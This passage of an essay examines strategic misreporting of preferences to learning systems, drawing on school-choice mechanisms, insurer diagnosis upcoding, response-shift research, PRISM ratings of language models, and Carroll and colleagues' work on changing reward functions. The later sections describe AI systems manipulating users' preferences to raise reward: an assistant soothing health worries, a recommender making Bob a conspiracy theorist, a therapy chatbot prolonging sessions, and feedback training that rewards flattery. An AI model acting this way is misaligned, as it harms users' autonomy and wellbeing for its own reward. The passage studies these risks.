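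Observers can learn more if similar families face different odds. Suppose 60% of families rank B first when the chance of getting A is 40%, but only 25% do so in a similar group where the chance is 80%. Then 35% of families value B at between 40% and 80% of A's worth, and at most 25% prefer B to A. A service could make the same kind of comparison by announcing different learning rates to similar groups of users.

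Agarwal and Somaini prove that researchers can recover the distribution of preferences if such conditions vary enough. Researchers can also recover it by using something that shifts preferences by a measurable amount, and for Cambridge, Agarwal and Somaini used the distance to each school. Using distance this way requires that families don't choose where to live because of unobserved tastes for particular schools.

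In a study of the Cambridge school assignment system, an estimated 83% of students got the school they had ranked first, but only 72% got the one they most wanted. In a version of the model with both strategic and sincere families, about a third reported sincerely. The conclusions depend on how families are assumed to behave. The average student is slightly better off under the Cambridge system than under a well-known strategyproof alternative if families choose their rankings optimally, but worse off if they report truthfully.

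We can apply this approach to Ana, who reported 6.8 before the arrival of a colleague who wanted 2. If we know the averaging rule and that she cares about both rounds equally, we can work back to her true ideal of 6. If we assume that the second round matters half as much to her, we get 6.3, and if we assume that she considers only the first round, we get 6.8. So to interpret her report, we need to know the rule, her beliefs about it and her patience. Researchers can look up a school district's rule and estimate the chances of admission from its records, but a commercial recommender's rule is usually secret and may change every week.

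*Robust Counterfactuals in Centralized Schools Choice Systems* (2025) warns that treating rankings as fully optimal may bias the results substantially. Weaker assumptions are safer, but they often give a range instead of a single answer. Suppose only that our listener exaggerates by 0 to 3 points each month. Then her taste was between 5 and 8 at the start and between 2 and 5 at the end, so it fell by 0 to 6 points. If we also assume that her exaggeration never grows, her taste fell by 0 to 3 points.

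Bertanha, Luflade and Mourifié (2023), in *Causal Effects in Matching Mechanisms with Strategically Reported Preferences*, calculate ranges of this kind for university admissions in Chile. In 2010, 88,000 students there could each list at most eight of 1,092 programmes. The researchers wanted to know how admission to a programme affects graduation for students with a given true first and second choice. The ranges were generally wide when the researchers assumed only that students ranked their listed programmes in true order of preference, but generally narrow when they also assumed that students who listed fewer than eight had revealed their full preferences.

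In many cases, the estimates that assumed everyone told the truth fell outside even the narrow ranges, although one might expect most students to have been truthful because about 80% listed fewer than eight programmes. Students' lists also changed when their scores were close to the admission cutoffs, many of which were easy to predict from earlier years.

### Does the behaviour change the taste?

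*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) distinguishes two ways of responding to a system that makes predictions about people. *Gaming* changes only the prediction, while *improvement* also changes the thing being predicted. In the paper's example, a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, so applicants start contributing more. This is improvement if contributing makes them better engineers, and gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more.

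Miller and colleagues measure improvement as the average true quality after people have responded to the system, minus the average before. To calculate it, one has to know which behaviour causes the quality and which is only a sign of it. They prove that anyone who can reliably design rules that encourage improvement must already have solved a causal problem of this kind.

Suppose a music player estimates how much a listener likes jazz. If she presses "like" on a song she has barely heard, she raises the estimate without changing her taste, which is gaming. If she plays jazz all week to raise the estimate, she may come to enjoy it, which would count as improvement. "Improvement" is a technical term here and doesn't mean that liking jazz makes her a better person. Her motive is the same in both cases, so evidence that she wanted to steer the player can't show that her taste stayed the same.

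The kind of report also doesn't show whether a preference has really changed. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a system uses only a feature that has no effect on true quality, yet people improve because changing that feature is easier if they also change one that does matter. Similarly, a "like" button can't directly change anyone's taste, but if it appears only at the end of a song, people who want to press it have to listen first, which may change their taste.

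### Finding the people who distort most

A designer may only need to know which people are most willing to misreport. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) addresses this question for US health insurers, which receive more government money when they report more diagnoses. In the paper's model, each insurer weighs the extra money against the burden of reporting false diagnoses. A parameter λ measures how much weight the insurer gives that burden, so an insurer with a lower λ is more willing to cheat.

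In one example, an insurer with true diagnosis rate *d* reports the rate *x* that maximises

x − λ(x − d)².

An insurer's best choice is to add 1/(2λ) to the true rate. The first insurer has λ = 10 and a true rate of 5%, so it reports 10%. The second has λ = 30 and sicker patients, with a true rate of 12%, so it reports about 13.7%. An observer who sees only the reported rates can calculate a minimum for each λ by assuming that every diagnosis is false. These minimums are 5 for the first insurer and about 3.7 for the second, which makes the second, more honest insurer look worse.

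Chang and colleagues prove that reported rates can't reveal λ, but that insurers can still be ranked by what each would have reported for the same patients. With a true rate of 5%, the second insurer would have reported 6.7%, compared with the first insurer's 10%. Chang and colleagues estimate these hypothetical rates by comparing patients with the same recorded characteristics. This works if the records include everything relevant to both a patient's diagnosis and their choice of insurer, if each insurer covers some patients of every kind, and if all insurers face the same payments and costs.

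In US Medicare data, the resulting ranking correlated with the prevalence of for-profit healthcare providers, which researchers already suspected of encouraging false diagnoses. This supports the method, but nobody had a list of insurers that had actually cheated to check the ranking against.

The method is harder to use for preferences because it assumes that the truth depends only on the case. Two honest insurers should agree about whether a patient has diabetes, but two honest annotators can disagree about whether a joke is funny. If a developer gave both annotators the same jokes, the method would classify whoever enjoys them more as exaggerating more. The developer would also have to see how each annotator's labels changed when those labels had no later effects.

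### Asking about the past

Patients who rate their health before and after treatment may use a different standard the second time. Health researchers call this *response shift*. *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* lists three forms: changes in people's internal standards (*recalibration*), in what matters to them (*reprioritisation*), and in what they understand by quality of life (*reconceptualisation*).

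Our listener may have recalibrated her rating scale. After five months of great jazz, she may save 8 for the very best recordings and give 5 to a song she enjoys as much as ever. In that case, she hasn't misreported and her taste hasn't changed. Reprioritisation, by contrast, is much closer to a real change of preference.

Researchers use a *then-test* to detect recalibration. When people give their second rating, they also re-rate their earlier state. Both ratings made at that time should reflect the same standard. In *How peoples' ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?*, 98 people had an average score of 36.4 before treatment and 12.7 afterwards, with lower scores meaning fewer problems. Looking back, they rated their condition before treatment at 32.4. Their improvement was 23.7 points by the original ratings but 19.7 by the then-test. Among the 14 people who received overdentures,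 it was 38.2 by the original ratings and 26.6 by the then-test.

Suppose the listener says in month five that her liking for jazz in month one was 5.5, though she rated it 8 at the time. By that answer, her taste has fallen by only half a point. But the then-test can't show whether the difference between 8 and 5.5 comes from recalibration, early exaggeration or poor memory. If the music player learns from her new answer, she has a reason to distort that one too.

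Memory errors are already a serious problem in medicine, where few patients have a reason to mislead anyone. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, says that no valid method exists for separating recalibration from memory errors, so it counted only differences of at least a tenth of the scale. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* tried to adjust for memory errors among older hospital patients, and concluded that these errors probably affect their retrospective ratings. *Impact of Response Shift on Time to Deterioration in Quality of Life*, a study of breast cancer patients, randomly varied whether patients rated the past or the present first, and asked them about the same starting point on two different dates. If patients' ratings of a remembered starting point keep changing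 over time, memory is a likely cause.

Researchers can avoid relying on memory by showing people what they said before. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had taken part two years earlier in PRISM, a project that collected ratings of language models. Each had written a short statement of how they wanted an AI to behave. The researchers showed each person their statement, asked whether it still represented their preferences and let them revise it. People who see their own words may stick to them to be consistent, so this method may underestimate change.

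### When there was no preference to report

So far, we have assumed that the listener had a definite preference each month. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings used to train language models don't reflect a definite preference. They distinguish *non-attitudes*, where someone answers without having any preference, from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. A constructed preference contains some information about what a person cares about, but it may change with the wording of the question.

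In 136 of 683 pairs from the PRISM data in which one person rated nearly the same exchange twice, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 44 such cases in which the exchange was exactly the same, 57% were classified as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person rated the reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive.

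These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't mean that most ratings in PRISM are non-attitudes. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement about whether an exchange contains anything people could have a preference about.

Inconsistent answers can still push a learner in one direction. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Less consistent people gave ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. So a shared lean in a group's reports doesn't prove that anyone was trying to steer the system.

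Repeating questions at different intervals helps separate non-attitudes from real change. If a listener rates the same song twice within an hour and her answers typically differ by 3 points, a fall from 8 to 5 over several months is weak evidence of change. If her answers within an hour almost always agree, the fall probably reflects a change in her taste, her rating standard or her reporting strategy. Consistency tests can't detect someone who exaggerates in the same way every time.

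Another possible test is to compare what people say they value with what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this for 1,396 people in PRISM. The participants had stated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as creativity and factual accuracy, and then rated 29,347 responses. They were in short research sessions and probably had little to gain by steering the models, so the comparison helps show how large a mismatch can be without strategic behaviour.

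Chen and colleagues tested whether people who said they cared more about a quality also rewarded it more, and the result depended on how the quality was measured. They first used features of the text, such as the number of figures and names as a sign that a response was informative, and detected no link. They then used other participants' impressions of the model that had written each response, and found a clear link. A researcher who had used only the first measure might have concluded that people misreported their priorities, when the fault lay in the measure.

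The ratings also depended on things the survey never asked about, such as length. Ratings rose by 5.6 points for each standard deviation of response length. The qualities people had rated above the others, out of seven, didn't detectably predict how much weight they gave to length, although people who said it was more important for an AI to reflect their values rewarded length less. Written comments about length were a more direct guide, since people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later. A specific question may therefore be a better check on someone's ratings than a general one.

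Even good measures may not reveal a change in one person's preferences. Chen and colleagues found evidence of stable differences in how much people cared about length and several other features. But when they randomly divided each person's conversations into two halves and estimated these preferences separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. People had a median of six conversations each, and simulations showed that a correlation this low is expected with so little data, even if everyone's preferences are stable. So if a researcher compared someone's first three conversations with her last three, the estimates would probably differ a great deal whether or not her preferences had changed.

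## Is strategic reporting wrong, and which preferences should count?

Suppose the tests show that a listener rated jazz at 8 but enjoyed it at only 5. Calling her rating a misreport describes only what she reported and why, not whether she did anything wrong.

The plainest objection is that the listener lied. The service asked how much she enjoyed the music, and she gave a false answer so that it would act on that answer. Even if a learner can't be deceived in the way a person can, the developers who rely on its estimates can be. Misreports can also leave other people worse off. If Ben gets his style on the shared assistant by claiming it is worth $4 a round to him instead of $2, and nobody charges him for it, he gains $2 a round and Ana loses $3. Finally, a false report stays in a record that affects others. A service may wrongly infer from the listener's ratings that jazz fans tire of jazz,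 and minority viewers who avoid mainstream clips make it harder for a recommender to recognise others like them.

In her defence, people often use feedback as an instruction. If she and the service both take thumbs-down to mean "play less of this", she neither misreports nor deceives anyone by pressing it during a song she likes. In other cases, the system would misread an honest answer, as the film service did with the horror fan who liked two spoofs.

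Some people also have no other way to be heard. When Boston was reconsidering how it assigned children to schools, one parent at a public hearing objected to losing "the little power that parents have" and to officials treating "strategizing" as a dirty word (quoted in Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda, 2009, *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice*).

These defences don't answer every objection. If everyone understood Ben's $4 as an instruction, he would deceive nobody, but Ana would still lose $3 a round.

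### Three cases

In the first case, someone skips a song she enjoys to keep similar songs out of her feed. She seems to wrong no one if the feed learns only from her and serves only her. Her misreporting is even easier to defend if the system profits from her impulses. One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot whose validating replies keep people talking while delaying their progress. A client who cuts these conversations short hides how long she would happily have continued, but the provider has little ground for complaint, since it built a system that uses her honest behaviour against her. If the service pools her data with other people's, her skips may affect them too, which gives her some reason to use a private mode if there is one.

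Ben's exaggeration is harder to defend, because he knows that the assistant weighs his claim against Ana's. But suppose his style is worth $4 to him, while Ana's is worth $3 to her and she claims $6. If Ben claims $8, the assistant chooses his style, as it would have if both had been honest. His claim is false, but it only cancels the effect of hers. This defence works only if he is right about Ana. If her style was in fact worth $6 to her, he has taken it from her by mistake.

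In the third case, someone reports a preference they hope to acquire. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking wastes time, but would like to value frivolity a little more. He could change by spending time with Gail, a friend whose balance of the two he admires. Suppose he uses a video service instead, and rates a comedy sketch 7 because he hopes to enjoy such sketches next year, although his actual enjoyment was only a 3.

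The philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people like Giang, who work towards values they can't yet fully appreciate. On her account, someone can have a good reason to take a music class before they can hear what is good about the music. Giang's 7 may therefore reflect a sincere aim, but it is still a false answer to "how much did you enjoy this?" The service may fill his feed with more comedy than he can tolerate and recommend the sketch to other serious people. If it also asked what he would like to enjoy more, he could answer both questions truthfully.

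### Who loses when others strategise?

Ben could protect himself only because he knew that Ana was exaggerating. Someone who doesn't know this, or refuses to lie, does worse. This is the fairness argument for strategyproof rules. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Pathak and Sönmez, 2008) examines it for Boston's schools. Until 2005, Boston, like Cambridge, gave each school's places first to the children who had ranked it first.

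In one example, three families compete for one place at each of three schools. School A prefers family 1 to family 3. School B prefers family 3, then family 2, then family 1.

| Family | True ranking | If all are honest | If family 1 ranks A first | Under the strategyproof rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, A, C | C | A | A |
| 2 | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | A | C | B |

Under the old rule, family 1 gets its last choice if everyone is honest, so it ranks A first and takes the place from family 3. Family 3, which was honest, then tries B, where it has the highest priority, but family 2 has already taken the place. Family 3 ends up with its last choice.

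Boston replaced this rule with *deferred acceptance*, under which every place remains provisional until no more children are applying. Family 3 still loses A, but it can then displace family 2 at B. Under the new rule, no family can gain by ranking the schools falsely.

Pathak and Sönmez prove that strategic families do at least as well under the old rule as under the new one, provided they reach the equilibrium that is best for them. This may explain why the leader of a parents' group that met to share tactics opposed the change. Many other families apparently didn't know the tactics. In data that Pathak and Sönmez cite, nearly 20% of students listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 27% of these students got no place at any school they listed.

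The reply is that truthful reporting may leave everyone worse off. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues give an example in which three children all rank three schools in the same order, and the schools have no preference among the children. The best school is worth 0.8 to each of the first two children and 0.6 to the third. The second-best is worth 0.2 to each of the first two and 0.4 to the third, and the worst is worth nothing to anyone. Under deferred acceptance, a lottery decides the places, and each child gets an average of 1/3. Under the old rule, the third family ranks the second-best school first and is sure to get it, which is worth 0.4. The other two children each have an even chance of getting the best school, and that chance is also worth 0.4. The third family's false ranking makes everyone better off because it reveals how little that family minds getting the second-best school.

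Under other conditions, strategising does hurt others. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also consider schools that rank every child strictly, and families who all rank the schools alike and know one another's preferences. If one more family then learns to strategise, no other family gains, and any gain it makes comes at another's expense. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, study large random markets in which many students have the same priority. Among both honest and strategic students, they find many who prefer the old rule and many who prefer the new one.

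Under a strategyproof rule, honest people don't have to guess what others will do, though they aren't guaranteed a better result. Not having to guess seems more valuable with a recommender than with a school system, because a recommender's rule is usually secret.

### Two honest requests

Honest reports don't settle what a system should do if the system also changes what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. She later tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Both requests truthfully report what she wants at the time, but the assistant may have influenced the second. If it aims to maximise her satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging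 good habits.

Researchers often model an AI system's choices as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to a new situation with some probability and a fixed *reward function* scores the result. Carroll and colleagues introduce a *dynamic-reward* version, in which the system's actions can also change the person's preference θ. Each θ has its own reward function, which can score any action, even one that affects the person when she has a different θ. The system's designer must therefore decide which θ's reward function should score each action. The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no way of behaving is best according to every preference the person could come to have.

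In one of their examples, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. A nudge makes her energised by the next round, and she is tired again whenever the trainer leaves her alone.

| | Trainer leaves her alone | Trainer nudges her |
|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana's score | 10 | −100 |
| Energised Diana's score | −100 | 100 |

The next table compares two plans over three rounds, starting with Diana tired.

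| Whose preferences count | Never nudge | Always nudge |
|---|---|---|
| Initial: tired Diana scores every round | 30 | −300 |
| Current: Diana scores each round as she is at the time | 30 | 100 |
| Final: Diana scores every round as she is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Reflectively endorsed, if she endorses her tired preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Reflectively endorsed, if she endorses her energised preferences | −300 | 300 |

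The trainer should leave her alone if her initial preferences count, and nudge her if her current or final preferences count. But if current preferences count, the answer also depends on how far ahead the trainer looks. Over two rounds, leaving her alone scores 20, while constant nudging scores 0.

Judging by the preferences she would endorse on reflection seems like the best answer, but it requires finding out what those preferences are. Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could put a person into the fully informed, calm and impartial state that some philosophers have in mind.

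Now suppose a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea now but would want to see more of the theories afterwards. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers as Diana's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only these numbers can produce both results.

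### Eight ways to choose

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the four in the table. Judging by current preferences rewards a system for making people easier to please, and they think recommenders trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using this objective. Judging by final preferences gives a system even more freedom to change people, since turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist earns a reward after a single round. They think this objective resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which annotators judge an answer when it may already have flattered or misled them.

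Judging by initial preferences protects Bob only if the system learns them before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it first asks him after that, it will try to keep him one. Judging by initial preferences can also push people into changes they will regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him one. Judging by reflectively endorsed preferences can have the same effect if the designer treats Derek's ambition as the endorsed preference.

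The other four objectives try to limit the system's influence:

- **Natural shifts** uses the preferences the person would have had in each round without the system. This allows for ordinary changes of mind, but it still makes Derek a poet if his ambition would have lasted.
- **Constrained real-time reward** uses current preferences, but allows only behaviour that leaves them to develop as they would have without the system. It rules out a tutor or therapist that helps someone develop better preferences.
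- **Myopic reward** looks only one round ahead. It can still choose clickbait, which gets a click now and makes the reader distrust later recommendations.
- **ParetoUD** allows only behaviour that every preference the person could come to have rates at least as highly as doing nothing. Among these options, it picks one that can't be improved for one preference without making it worse for another.

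All four leave Diana on the couch. ParetoUD lets tired Diana veto any nudge, although energised Diana would score three rounds of inaction at −300. The veto works in only one direction because the rule compares everything with doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept systems that do very little or make difficult moral judgements about which influence is acceptable. Their examples are deliberately simple, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would.

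### Bob's reason to exaggerate

If the system uses current preferences, Bob can protect himself by exaggerating. Over three rounds, constant exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which beats the 30 for leaving him alone. If he claims that the first exposure is worth −200 to him, the total for constant exposure falls to 0, and the system leaves him alone. Over ten rounds, he would have to claim that the first exposure is worth less than −800. Carroll and colleagues call this strategic voting between a person's selves, and point out that it has no natural end, because the later Bob could exaggerate in return.

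Bob's claim is false, but he has a good defence. He objects to having his preferences changed, and the system lets him report only how much he likes each recommendation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework similarly lacks a direct way to express preferences about changes in one's preferences. If Bob could report which changes he would accept, he could object without exaggerating.

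Pettigrew thinks that when our values may change, we should choose using our present beliefs and a weighted average of our past, present and future values. If we apply this to the two possible Dianas, constant nudging comes out ahead when energised Diana gets more than about 35% of the weight. Equal weights would favour nudging her, but they would also favour turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. To treat the two cases differently, we need a reason to give Bob's later self less weight, and Pettigrew devotes the second half of his book to how such weights should be set. He is writing about people who choose for themselves, so a company that chooses for them needs further justification, especially if it profits from the change.

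Diana and Bob would both approve of the change afterwards, so we can't use their later approval to judge which influence was acceptable. What they hoped for beforehand may be a better guide. If tired Diana hates being nudged but says she would like to come to enjoy exercise, the nudges serve an aim she already has. Bob has no such aim. An aspirational report like Diana's adds information that the scores leave out, but she should be able to withdraw it, since she can't yet know what enjoying exercise would be like.

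The system may have influenced the aspiration too, for instance by showing her fitness videos for months. A designer could reduce this risk by asking what she hopes for before the system has had much time to affect her. But if that first answer determines how the system may change her later, she has a strong reason to choose it for its effects.
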